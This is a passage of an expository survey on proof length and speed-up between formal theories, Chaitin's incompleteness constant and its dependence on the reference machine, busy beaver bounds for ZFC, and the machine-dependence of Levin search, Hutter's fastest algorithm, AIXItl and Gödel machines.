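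The inference is valid in first-order logic, but Boolos estimated that any first-order derivation has at least f(4, 4) symbols. The obvious derivation applies the last premise about f(5, 5) times. Lemmas like those in the cut-elimination example each shorten it by one exponential, which isn't enough because f(5, 5) is an exponential tower with more than f(4, 4) levels.

Second-order logic adds axioms stating that for any condition there is a set of the things that meet it. Let N be the set of things that belong to every set that contains 1 and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. D holds for everything in N. One can show that f applied to two members of N gives another member of N. Since 5 is in N, so is f(5, 5), and therefore D holds for f(5, 5). According to Ketland, the full proof fills less than a page. The formal version in *Boolos Curious Inference* has fourteen lemmas, which the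 proof assistant Isabelle verifies quickly.

Boolos inferred that no standard first-order system can be a good idealisation of how people recognise valid arguments, since they see at once that this one is valid. Ketland gives an everyday example of the pigeonhole principle. If 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. This can be proved in a few lines using numbers and functions. Without them, one has to express "there are 100 people" with quantifiers and "not equal", and Ketland thinks the shortest derivation probably has more than 10⁸ symbols. His figure is an estimate, not a proved lower bound like the one for finite consistency statements. He argues that philosophers who deny that numbers and sets exist have trouble explaining how anyone knows that inferences like the one about houses are valid.

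Friedman found an example closer to ordinary mathematics. Kruskal's theorem says that in any infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree embeds in a later one, which roughly means that its branching pattern appears inside the later tree. A finite version says that there is a number n such that, in any sequence of n trees whose k-th tree has at most k + 10 vertices, some tree embeds in a later one. PA proves this, because one can in principle name a suitable n and check every sequence. Friedman showed that the shortest proof in PA has at least as many symbols as a tower of 1,000 twos. The length of a PA proof that some number exists limits how large the smallest such number can be, and here the smallest n is too large for a shorter proof. Second-order arithmetic has a short proof that derives the finite version from Kruskal's theorem. The example qualifies Pudlak's remark that lower bounds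 exist only for artificial statements or very weak systems, unless one regards the number 10 in it as artificial.

### Shorter proofs without new theorems

An extension of T is conservative if it proves no new sentences in T's language. Such an extension can still shorten proofs enormously, but the speed-up has a computable bound.

Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) extends ZF with classes, collections that may be too large to be sets. Both theories include the axiom of choice here, and they prove exactly the same statements about sets. But Pudlak showed that their proofs can differ in length. The statement that no ZF proof of at most tₙ symbols ends in a contradiction has a GB proof whose length grows no faster than n², while any ZF proof of it needs at least (tₙ)^ε symbols.

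GB can't prove Con(ZF) outright, since ZF would then prove it too. The proof instead uses a property I of numbers found by Robert Solovay. GB proves that I holds for 0, that it holds for x + 1 whenever it holds for x, and that if it holds for x, then ZF has no contradiction of at most x symbols. The definition of I quantifies over all classes, and the induction available in GB doesn't cover such definitions, so GB can't prove that I holds for every number. But it can prove that I holds for tₙ, with a proof of polynomial length that uses the same chain of properties as in the cut-elimination example.

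The gap can't be much larger than this. Solovay showed that a GB proof of n symbols can be converted into a ZF proof no longer than a tower of exponentials whose height is proportional to √n. Fischer (2014) notes in *Truth and Speed-Up* that Solovay's method also applies to PA and ACA₀, a conservative extension of PA that adds sets of numbers defined by arithmetical formulas.

Fischer compares two conservative ways of adding a truth predicate to PA. One adds an axiom for each arithmetical sentence, such as "'1 + 1 = 2' is true if and only if 1 + 1 = 2". This gives at most polynomial speed-up. A proof of n symbols contains only formulas nested less than n deep, and PA can define truth for those. Replacing the truth predicate with this definition, and adding proofs of the axioms that used the predicate, lengthens the proof only polynomially.

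The other theory, PT⁻, has general laws, such as "a conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are true". Its speed-up over PA is non-elementary, meaning that it exceeds any fixed number of iterated exponentials. PT⁻ proves the consistency of PA up to any x that has a property like I, and the rest of the argument is the same as for GB. Fischer suggests that significant speed-up is a sign that a truth predicate adds expressive power, even if it adds no arithmetical theorems.

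Parikh applied the same pattern to an inconsistent theory. He added to PA a predicate "feasible", with axioms stating that 0 is feasible, that x + 1 is feasible whenever x is, and that some huge number θ is not. Induction doesn't apply to the new predicate. These axioms are contradictory, but deriving a contradiction from them takes a very long proof. If an arithmetical sentence has a proof in this theory that is short enough relative to θ, the sentence is also a theorem of PA.

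The size of a speed-up also depends on which theorems one counts. RCA₀ is a weak theory of numbers and sets in which the only sets that must exist are computable ones. Ramsey's theorem for pairs states that if we colour every pair of natural numbers red or blue, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs in one colour. *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size* (Wong 2020) studies the theory obtained by adding this theorem and weak Kőnig's lemma to RCA₀. If a sentence has a certain logical form, called ∀Σ⁰₂, any proof of it in the stronger theory can be translated into RCA₀ with only a polynomial increase in length. But over all theorems of RCA₀, the speed-up exceeds every computable function, because RCA₀ doesn't prove Ramsey's theorem. The theorems that show this are disjunctions that contain Ramsey's theorem, so they are not ∀Σ⁰₂ sentences.

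The speed-up also depends on the weaker theory used for comparison. *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size* (2026) shows that the cohesive Ramsey theorem, a consequence of Ramsey's theorem, gives at most polynomial speed-up over RCA₀ for Wong's class, but non-elementary speed-up over a version of RCA₀ with less induction. RCA₀ with Σ⁰₂ collection added is closer in strength to Ramsey's theorem, and *Π⁰₄ conservation of Ramsey's theorem for pairs* (2024) leaves open whether Ramsey's theorem gives exponential speed-up over that theory.

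Proof lengths can differ greatly even between two sets of axioms for the same theory. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (2026) proves speed-ups of this kind that are at least double-exponential. One standard set of axioms for the algebra of real numbers has a separate axiom for each odd degree, stating that every polynomial of that degree has a root. For each n, the paper gives a theorem whose proofs from these axioms must use an axiom for a degree greater than 2^(2ⁿ − 1), which is more than 9 × 10¹⁸ when n = 6. These theorems have far shorter proofs from Alfred Tarski's axioms.

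### Comparing two theorems after adding axioms

Every proof in a theory is still a proof when we add axioms, so adding axioms never lengthens a theorem's shortest proof. For example, a theorem with a proof of at most 1,000 symbols in Peano arithmetic (PA) still has one in every extension of PA. Lower bounds on proof length and comparisons of proof lengths can fail in an extension, and how easily they fail depends on the added axioms.

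If the new axiom A is already a theorem of T, we can remove it from any proof by putting its own proof at the start. Therefore

‖B‖ in T ≤ ‖B‖ in T + A, plus ‖A‖ in T.

This resembles the invariance theorem, with the length of A's proof in place of the interpreter constant. If A takes 500 symbols to prove, adding it as an axiom cannot change which of two theorems has the shorter proof when their proof lengths in T differ by more than 500. A similar bound holds for any finite number of redundant axioms, but not for an infinite list, as the axioms for real numbers illustrate.

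For other extensions S, suppose that an increasing function f satisfies ‖B‖ in T ≤ f(‖B‖ in S) for all the theorems we want to compare. If ‖B‖ in T is greater than f(‖C‖ in T), then B's shortest proof in S is also longer than C's. If B's were no longer than C's, ‖B‖ in T would be at most f(‖C‖ in S), which is at most f(‖C‖ in T) because moving to S can't lengthen C's shortest proof.

If f(x) = x², for example, a theorem that takes more than 10,000 symbols to prove in T still needs a longer proof in the stronger theory than one that takes 100 in T. Polynomial speed-up therefore preserves the difference between polynomial and exponential growth, as a change of Frege system does. For GB and ZF, f grows like a tower of exponentials, so an exponential gap between the proof lengths of two theorems in ZF may disappear in GB.

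If S proves something new in T's language, and T contains basic arithmetic, then no computable margin in T guarantees that one theorem is also harder than another in S. For any computable f, T has theorems B and C such that B's shortest proof in T is longer than f(‖C‖ in T), but B is no harder than C in S. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem gives a B whose shortest proof is far longer in T than in S. Let C be "if D then D", where D is as long as B's shortest proof in S. No theory can prove C in fewer symbols than C contains, so B is no harder than C in S. But C has a proof in T only a few times as long as C, and we can choose B so that its shortest proof in T exceeds f of that length.

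Pudlak calls these results "rather disturbing" for anyone who hopes to show that a problem is hard because its solution has no short proof. Even if someone proved that P ≠ NP has no proof of feasible length in ZF, there might still be a short one in ZF + Con(ZF), and most people who accept ZF would accept the extra axiom. Pudlak suggests also studying weaker theories and finding which are adequate for which problems.

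## Can description length measure the strength of a theory?

Logicians usually call one theory stronger than another if it proves everything the other proves and more. This ordering leaves many pairs of theories unranked and doesn't assign a number to any theory. In the 1970s, Chaitin proved a theorem that seemed to supply such a number, measured in bits.

### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

Let U be a universal machine and T a consistent theory with enough arithmetic. By the theorem, there is a number L such that T does not prove "K_U(x) > L" for any string x.

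To prove it, we write a program that searches through all proofs in T until it finds one of a sentence "K_U(x) > L", and then prints x. Suppose this program takes 5,000 bits, including the axioms of T but not the number L, and encoding L takes 2⌊log₂ L⌋ + 1 bits. If we set L to 5,025, it takes 25 bits, so the whole program is 5,025 bits long. If the search succeeded, a program of 5,025 bits would print x, and T could prove this by following the computation. But T would also have proved that no program of at most 5,025 bits prints x, so T would be inconsistent. The search therefore never succeeds.

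Yet "K_U(x) > L" is true of all but finitely many strings x, because there are only finitely many programs of up to L bits. T can, however, prove every true sentence of the form "K_U(x) ≤ n" by setting out the run of a program of at most n bits that outputs x.

Some such L exists on every universal machine. Bauwens and colleagues mention a more general fact that also holds for every optimal machine. If an algorithm gives correct lower bounds on complexity for some strings and no answer for the rest, its lower bounds never exceed some fixed number. That number depends on the machine.

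### Chaitin's interpretation

Chaitin (1982), in *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, argued that a theorem can't follow from axioms that contain less information than the theorem. He compared this to trying to derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms.

The comparison comes from a version of the proof that relates L to the length of the axioms. The search program now combines a shortest program that lists the theorems of T with a fixed part that is the same for every theory. The fixed part counts the bits in that shortest program and calculates L from the count. If the fixed part takes 1,000 bits and T has a description of n bits, L can be n + 1,000. A theory with a 4,000-bit description therefore can't prove that any string has a complexity above 5,000. Many readers concluded that L measures the power of a theory and that the information in its axioms determines L.

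In *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998), Raatikainen objects that the proof gives a value of L that is large enough, but not necessarily the smallest. He calls the smallest L that works the characteristic constant of T, written c_T, following Michiel van Lambalgen, who criticised Chaitin's interpretation in 1989. Chaitin's proof shows only that c_T is at most n + 1,000.

The difference can be huge. Suppose we add to PA the axiom m = m, where m is a number with a million random digits. Describing the new axioms takes more than three million bits, but the theorems stay the same, so c_T does too. Raatikainen adds that the axioms of ZFC (ZF set theory with the axiom of choice) appear simpler than those of primitive recursive arithmetic, a far weaker theory.

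He proposes that c_T depends on the first program that runs forever without T being able to prove it, which is only partly right. T can prove what every shorter program does, so c_T is at least the length of that first program. But c_T may be greater, because a proof of "K_U(x) > n" only has to show that no program of up to n bits prints x. For example, if the first program searches for a contradiction in T and prints 0 when it finds one, T can't prove that it runs forever but can prove that it never prints 1.

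Raatikainen also shows that no general method can find this first program for every theory. If one could, we could add as an axiom that the program runs forever, find the first such program for the new theory, and repeat. This would eventually list every program that never halts, which would solve the halting problem.

### How the machine changes the constant

The simplest change is to lengthen every program. Let U′ accept only inputs that begin with k zeros, and run U on the bits after those zeros. Every description is then exactly k bits longer. Basic arithmetic is enough to prove this, so T proves "K_U′(x) > n + k" exactly when it proves "K_U(x) > n". The constant of every theory therefore rises by k. If k is a million, even a very weak theory has a constant above a million, but the differences between theories' constants stay the same.

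Changing the machine can also change those differences. Suppose a machine's only one-bit program is 1, and every other program is a 0 followed by a program of U. On input 1, the machine searches for a proof in ZFC that some string has complexity above 1, and prints that string. By Chaitin's argument, the search never succeeds if ZFC is consistent, so ZFC's constant is 1. The constants of PA and of Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory without induction, are also 1, because ZFC proves everything they prove about complexity, and they can prove that no string has a zero-bit program. Raatikainen measures complexity by a program's position in a numbered list instead of its length, and in his version all the constants are 0.

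We can also choose a machine on which a theory T with a tiny description proves large lower bounds on complexity. On this machine, the program 1 prints the axioms of T, and every other program must start with a million zeros. T then has a one-bit description, yet it proves that the string 0 has a complexity above a million. This doesn't contradict Chaitin's inequality, because the fixed part of his search program now takes more than a million bits.

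One can call these machines unnatural and instead use a published small language such as Tromp's. Raatikainen grants that his codings are bizarre, but denies that any one coding is privileged. Even changing the order in which a coding lists a Turing machine's instructions can change the constants radically.

Van Lambalgen complained that nobody knew whether ZF has a larger constant than PA, or how to find out. Raatikainen replied that the question has no definite meaning until someone chooses a machine. In 2011, Shingo Ibuka, Makoto Kikuchi and Hirotaka Kikyo showed that two theories have different constants on at least one universal machine if and only if one of them proves a universal sentence that the other doesn't. A universal sentence, such as Con(PA), is a statement that every number has a certain property that a computer can check.

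Half of this is easy to prove. "K_U(x) > n" is a universal sentence, because it means that no program of n bits or fewer prints x, however many steps it runs. Theories that prove the same universal sentences therefore have the same constant on every machine.

For the other half, suppose T proves a universal sentence A and S does not. We again reserve the program 1 and make it search for a counterexample to A. If it finds one, it looks for a proof in S that some string has complexity above 1, then prints that string. T proves that there is no counterexample, so it proves that the program prints nothing and that every string has complexity above 1.

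S can't prove this for any string. If it could, S + not-A would prove that both searches succeed and that the printed string has a one-bit program. That would contradict what S had proved about the string, so S + not-A would be inconsistent and S would prove A, which it doesn't. On this machine, c_S is therefore 1 and c_T is at least 2. If S also proves a universal sentence that T doesn't, another machine reverses the order.

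The choice of machine has a similar effect on the halting probability, the chance that a universal prefix-free machine halts when coin tosses supply its input. Robert Solovay built a machine for which ZFC can't determine a single binary digit of this probability. *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness* (Calude, 2002) shows that every universal machine has a counterpart with the same halting probability for which ZFC can determine at most the digits before the first 0. Both results assume that ZFC proves no false arithmetical sentences. How many digits ZFC can determine therefore depends on how we specify the machine, even if the probability stays the same.

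Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin’s Incompleteness Theorem*, considers a new way to vindicate Chaitin's claims, based on later refinements of the theorem.

### Turing machines that ZFC can't settle

Another way to measure a theory's strength is to count the states of Turing machines. Tibor Radó invented the busy beaver game in 1962 (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps any n-state machine takes before halting. In the usual version, the machines use two tape symbols and start on a blank tape.

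A Turing machine can list the consequences of ZFC and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, this machine runs forever. Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, explains that ZFC can't prove this, because it would then prove its own consistency. If the machine has n states, ZFC can't prove the value of BB(n) either. Given that value, ZFC could prove that the machine is still running after BB(n) steps, and therefore that it never halts.

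The threshold for ZFC is the smallest number from which on ZFC can't prove any value of BB. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, it lies between 6 and 215, assuming that ZFC is sound. The lower limit is 6 because BB(5) is known. Each upper limit comes from an explicit machine. A 2015 thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (2015), gave the first, with 340,943 states. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, reduced this to 7,910, and others have continued:

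| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 588 | 12 July 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 549 | 16 July 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
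| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The last three have formal proofs in the proof checker Rocq. The 7,910-state machine depends on a statement that Harvey Friedman says is independent of ZFC, but he has not published a proof.

ZFC stayed the same while the bound fell from 7,910 states to 215. Part of the drop comes from better programming, and part from replacing ZFC with theories that are easier to write down. In comments by Ligocki and House, Matthew House explains that O'Rear's machine, Wade's, and those between them search for contradictions in ZF without the axiom of regularity. If ZFC were inconsistent, one could translate the proof of the contradiction into this smaller theory by restricting its statements to a suitable class of sets. The machines therefore halt if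 and only if ZFC is inconsistent. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) notes that the 230-state machine uses a theory that seems to need only one axiom scheme.

The published bounds therefore don't rank theories by strength. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 372-state machine for PA, from February 2026, although PA is much weaker than ZFC. The 215-state machine also gives a better bound for PA, because PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent. In November, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. This lowers the bound for PA again but not for ZFC, because ZFC can prove that New Foundations is consistent.

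The true thresholds may be far lower than these bounds. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF's threshold is at most 20 states and PA's at most 10. He later wondered, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, whether ZFC's threshold could be as low as 7, 8 or 9.

### Counting symbols or bits instead of states

Counting states makes sense only if the number of tape symbols is fixed. Claude Shannon showed in 1956 how to turn a machine with n states and m symbols into one with two states and 4mn + m symbols. His method turns the 215-state machine into one with two states and 1,722 symbols.

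We can convert states into bits by writing out the machine's table of 2n instructions, where n is the number of states. Each instruction has 4n + 1 options, one for halting and 4n for the combinations of symbol, direction and next state. The table therefore takes about 2n log₂(4n + 1) bits, or about 4,200 for 215 states and 236,500 for 7,910. The bound fell by a factor of 56 in bits, compared with 37 in states. Renaming the states doesn't change what a machine does, so a code that ignored their names could save about 1,350 bits for the smaller machine.

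Lambda calculus gives another scale. BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* measures expressions in bits, using Tromp's binary code, and defines a busy beaver function whose value at n is the size of the largest finished result that any n-bit expression can produce. A 49-bit expression produces a result larger than Graham's number, a huge number from combinatorics. A 201-bit expression uses a function that grows faster than every function that PA can prove has a value for every input.

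These examples don't give a threshold for PA or ZFC, because their calculations finish, and even weak theories can prove that a particular calculation finishes if it does. A threshold requires an expression whose calculation never finishes, although the theory can't prove this. Translating the 215-state machine into lambda calculus gives such an expression for ZFC, so ZFC's threshold is at most about 4,200 bits plus the length of an interpreter for Turing machines. BusyBeaverWiki gives exact values up to 39 bits, so the threshold is at least 40. ZFC's threshold is therefore between 6 and 215 when measured in Turing machine states, and between 40 and several thousand when measured in bits of lambda calculus. Writing a shorter program directly in lambda calculus could lower the second upper limit without affecting the first.

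### Comparing theories on one machine

On a fixed machine, the constants preserve part of the usual ordering of theories by strength. If S proves everything that T proves, then c_S is at least as large as c_T, and the same holds for the busy beaver thresholds. If c_S is strictly larger, S proves a lower bound on complexity that T can't prove for any string.

We learn very little about two theories from the fact that they have the same constant. Van Lambalgen used a theorem of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy to argue that infinitely many theories of increasing strength between PA and ZF have the same constant. In his view, the constant reflects only a theory's theorems about complexity, not the information in the theory as a whole.

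A much less useful theory can also have a larger constant. Raatikainen compares Robinson arithmetic with second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for almost all ordinary mathematics. He raises the constant of Robinson arithmetic by adding a finite list of true sentences about programs that never halt. A single sentence is enough. If second-order arithmetic has the constant n, it proves "K_U(x) > n − 1" for some string x. Adding this sentence to Robinson arithmetic gives Robinson arithmetic the constant n as well. Adding a true sentence "K_U(y) > n" instead gives it a larger constant than second-order arithmetic, although the extended theory still proves hardly any mathematics.

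Busy beaver numbers allow a more informative comparison, based on consistency. If an n-state machine halts exactly when T is inconsistent, then PA with the true value of BB(n) as an extra axiom proves Con(T), an observation Aaronson credits to Oscar Cunningham. The value of BB(192) is enough to prove the consistency of New Foundations, and BB(215) is enough for ZFC. A machine from February 2026 shows that BB(493) is enough for ZFC plus an axiom about very large infinite sets (that there are arbitrarily large subtle cardinals). A smaller machine for any of these theories would lower that theory's number, and nobody knows how small the smallest one is.

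## What do guarantees for program and proof search depend on?

Computer scientists often call an algorithm optimal if no other algorithm beats it by more than a constant factor. This definition compares growth rates, so it ignores the size of the constant. But when an algorithm searches through programs or proofs, the constant is usually exponential in the length of some program or proof, so a different machine or different axioms can change it enormously.

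### Levin search

Levin published a universal search method in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Factoring is one, since anyone can check two factors by multiplying them. Hutter introduces the idea with two algorithms, either of which might be the faster one. Running both side by side at half speed gives the answer in at most twice the time of the faster one. Levin search extends this to all programs. Each program p gets a share 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computing time, and the search stops when some program's output passes the check. For every program p that solves the problem, the search takes at most

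2^(ℓ(p)) · (running time of p, including the check).

The first factor counts as a constant because it is the same for a ten-digit number and a thousand-digit number. For a 100-bit program, it is about 10³⁰. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) identifies this constant as what limits the method in practice.

Suppose the 100 bits are the program's length on V, and U needs c extra bits to run V's programs. The factor on U may then be as large as 2^(100 + c). An interpreter that adds c bits to description length therefore multiplies the guaranteed running time by 2ᶜ, which is about 10³⁹ for Tromp's 130-bit interpreter. We can also design a machine whose one-bit program 0 is the best factoring algorithm we know. Levin search on that machine takes at most twice as long as the algorithm, but only because the machine already contains the algorithm the search is meant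 to find.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives an example of how little "the same up to a constant" can mean. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's textbook describes a simple version of the search that gives the first program on a list half of the steps, the second a quarter, and so on. This slows the k-th program by a factor of 2ᵏ. A more careful version slows it by a factor of at most about k², up to a constant. For the thousandth program, the two factors are about 10³⁰¹ and a million. Yet the simple version is at most a constant factor slower than the careful one, because the careful version is also a program on the list. If it is number 5,000, the constant is about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰.

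### The time that simulation takes

The factor 2ᶜ accounts only for the extra length of the program. Interpreting a program also takes extra steps, and Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, distinguishes three degrees of slowdown. In the worst case, the slowdown factor depends on both the program and its input. In the middle case, it depends only on the program, and in the best case, it is the same for all programs and inputs. Turing's original universal machine falls in the worst case because it keeps the program and the data on one tape, and its head may have to travel between them at every simulated step, so the slowdown grows with the amount of data. Interpreters for languages like Scheme, which can follow a pointer in one step, typically achieve the middle case.

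*Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) uses a universal Turing machine that needs at most a constant times t log t steps to imitate t steps of another machine. Imitating a million steps therefore takes at most about 20 million steps, times the constant. According to *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), replacing a multi-tape machine with a one-tape machine can square the running time, so a million steps could become a trillion.

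These slowdowns are not constant factors, so they limit Levin search's guarantee, which applies only to programs on the same machine. If V runs an algorithm in t steps and U needs t² steps to imitate it, the search on U may fall behind the algorithm on V by a factor that grows without limit. But Levin search on U still takes polynomial time if some program on V finds and checks solutions in polynomial time and U imitates V with a polynomial slowdown.

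Dewey (2014), in *Additively efficient universal computers*, argues that some physically possible computers could do much better. He calls a computer u additively efficient if, for every other computer i, there are a program p and a constant c such that u, given p and then any input x, produces i's output using at most c more resources than i does. The idea, which comes from the physicist David Deutsch, is that a machine that can build other machines can build the one it needs and hand over the input, instead of imitating it step by step. Dewey proves that this works if the resources needed for building don't depend on the input and a whole run uses at most the sum of the resources its parts use. His worked example is a Turing machine with 28 states and five symbols, on which a five-symbol program can write any other program on the tape and start it. Jones describes a similar possibility,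 an interpreter that first compiles a program into its own language and then jumps to the result.

Dewey models his argument on the invariance theorem, with running time in place of program length. He concedes that no present-day computer is additively efficient. His definition also compares computers only within one "setting", such as the physical world or the programs of one Turing machine, and by one kind of resource, so the setting and the resource are choices too. Additive efficiency would not remove the factor 2ᶜ from Levin search either, because a program that is c bits longer gets a 2ᶜ times smaller share of the time, however efficiently it runs.

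### Penalising slow programs

Levin also combined length and time in a single measure of complexity:

Kt_U(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ t : p outputs x on U within t steps }.

Levin search reaches x after roughly 2 to the power Kt_U(x) steps. Lengthening the program by one bit increases the search time as much as doubling the program's running time.

Suppose the best program for x on V has 100 bits and runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, so Kt_V(x) is 140. If U needs a 130-bit interpreter and squares the running time, the same program gives a value of 100 + 130 + 80 = 310 on U. If U needs only t log₂ t steps to simulate t steps, the value is about 275. Ordinary description lengths on two universal machines differ by at most a constant, but this difference also grows with the running time. With an efficient machine it grows extremely slowly, and *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* treats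 the logarithmic slowdown as inessential for all its results. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) accordingly begins its definitions of time-bounded complexity by fixing "a time-efficient universal machine".

In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber used the same trade-off to define the speed prior, a computable alternative to the Solomonoff prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) show in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior gives a weight of 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t to a program p that prints the data in t steps. They also study a variant with the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t. Running a program through a 130-bit interpreter can divide its weight by 2¹³⁰ in the variant and by 2²⁶⁰ in Schmidhuber's prior, where each bit counts twice. The interpreter's slowdown reduces the weight further.

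For prediction, the slowdown means that the extra loss from using a bad machine is no longer bounded by a constant. If a 100-bit program on V prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps, the variant's total log loss on those bits is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits. With the same interpreter and squared running times, the bound for U is 230 + 4 log₂ n bits.

| Length of the data | Limit on V | Limit on U | Difference |
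|---|---|---|---|
| A million bits | 140 | 310 | 170 |
| A trillion bits | 180 | 389 | 209 |

With the Solomonoff prior, the same interpreter would add at most 130 bits. Still, both limits grow only logarithmically. Filan and colleagues prove that predictions from either speed prior contain at most logarithmically many errors on any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time. They assume a universal machine that simulates others with a polynomial slowdown, so the bound is logarithmic on every such machine, though the constants differ.

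### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search needs a quick way to check solutions. Hutter's algorithm of 2002 dispenses with the check by searching for proofs. The user supplies a program p\* that solves the problem, perhaps very slowly, or a formal specification of the solution. Three processes then run in parallel on an input x:

- The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof shows that some program p always gives the same output as p\* and stays within a time bound t_p, the process adds p and t_p to a list.
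- The second also gets 10% and calculates the listed time bounds for the input x.
- The third gets 80% and runs the program with the lowest bound found so far. It stops after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps, and each time starts again with the program that is then the best.

For every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p.

The restarts can quadruple the number of steps, and the third process gets only 80% of the time, so the overall factor is 4/0.8 = 5. Hutter could reduce this factor to just above 4, while *The New AI* gives a factor just above 1 for his algorithm. The constant d_p is 40 · 2^(ℓ(p) + ℓ(t_p)), so it depends on the reference machine in the same way as Levin's factor. The constant c_p depends on the proof system. If the shortest proof about p has L bits, c_p is about 40 · 2^(L + 1) · L², up to a constant factor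 in the time for checking a proof.

Suppose L is 10,000 and that last factor is 1. Then c_p is about 10³⁰²⁰ steps. If different axioms or rules shorten the proof to 1,000 bits, c_p falls to about 10³⁰⁹. Two proof systems whose proofs differ in length by a factor of ten would count as equivalent under polynomial simulation, but here that difference changes c_p by a factor of about 10²⁷¹¹. Both values of c_p are far too large for a practical search. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second could finish the search within a second only if the proof had at most 42 bits, about five characters of text.

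Gary Miller's primality test of 1976 shows how an axiom can shorten such a proof. The test is fast, and Miller's argument that it is always correct relies on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof of correctness is fairly short if the hypothesis is taken as an axiom, but otherwise a proof by this route must also include a proof of the hypothesis. Hutter's algorithm eventually finds any proof that exists, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the proof's length.

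A stronger theory can also add programs to the list that had no proof before. The guarantee covers only programs with a proof, and this restriction is essential. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them, a much faster one exists. Hutter avoids the theorem by comparing his algorithm only with programs that provably solve the problem. He also shows that if one starts from the shortest program that is provably equivalent to p\*, the result is nearly the shortest such program as well as nearly the fastest. Which programs count as shortest and fastest here depends on the theory used for the proofs.

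The proof system that Hutter's algorithm uses can't prove the algorithm correct. Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with pointing out that such a proof would also prove the system's consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. A version that searches for proofs in PA therefore never finds a proof of its own correctness, but one that searches in ZFC can find a proof that the PA version is correct, because ZFC proves that the theorems of PA are true.

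### AIXItl

AIXItl, the computable relative of AIXI, also relies on proofs, but its designer must set three limits in advance: l bits for program length, t steps for each decision, and L bits for proof length. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a design in which each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward. Before acting, AIXItl checks all L-bit strings and keeps the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate the expected reward. At every step, it then runs the remaining programs of at most l bits and takes the action with the highest estimate. The preparation takes time of order L² · 2^L, and each action takes time of order 2^l · t. No program within the limits ever outputs a higher estimate than AIXItl does.

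AIXItl's behaviour depends on the choice of formalism because it limits programs to length l and running time t. Suppose l is 1,000 bits and a good program is 950 bits long on V but 1,080 on U. AIXItl on U never runs it. Raising l by 130 would admit the program, but would also multiply the time for each action by 2¹³⁰. A program that finishes within t steps on V may also need more than t steps on U. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* leaves this problem aside by assuming that one machine can simulate another in linear time.

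Proofs have a similar cutoff. If L is 1,000, AIXItl cannot use a program whose shortest proof has 1,100 bits, whereas Hutter's fastest algorithm would find that proof after searching about 2¹⁰⁰ times longer than it would for a 1,000-bit proof. Suppose one program earns a reward of 0.5 per step and has a short proof in PA, while another earns 0.9 but its proof requires Con(PA). AIXItl follows the first program if it uses PA, and the second if it uses PA + Con(PA) and the proof fits within L bits. Adding axioms never removes a candidate, because the old proofs remain valid. But a false axiom might admit a program that overstates its reward, and AIXItl could then choose it over a better one.

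The search may miss some useful programs whatever axioms it uses. Hutter notes that a program might act well but be unable to justify its actions by stating a high reward in reasonable time.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposed a design in which the proof searcher can replace itself. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the costs and rewards, and whatever the designer knows or assumes about the environment. The searcher looks for new code and a proof that running this code now has higher expected utility than continuing the search. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the code, which may rewrite any part of the software, including the searcher.

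Schmidhuber proves that each such rewrite is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent. The alternative to a rewrite is to keep searching, and the utility of searching already includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. So the machine doesn't make a rewrite when waiting for another would be better. But this guarantee is relative to the given axioms and the initial searcher, and it doesn't ensure that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

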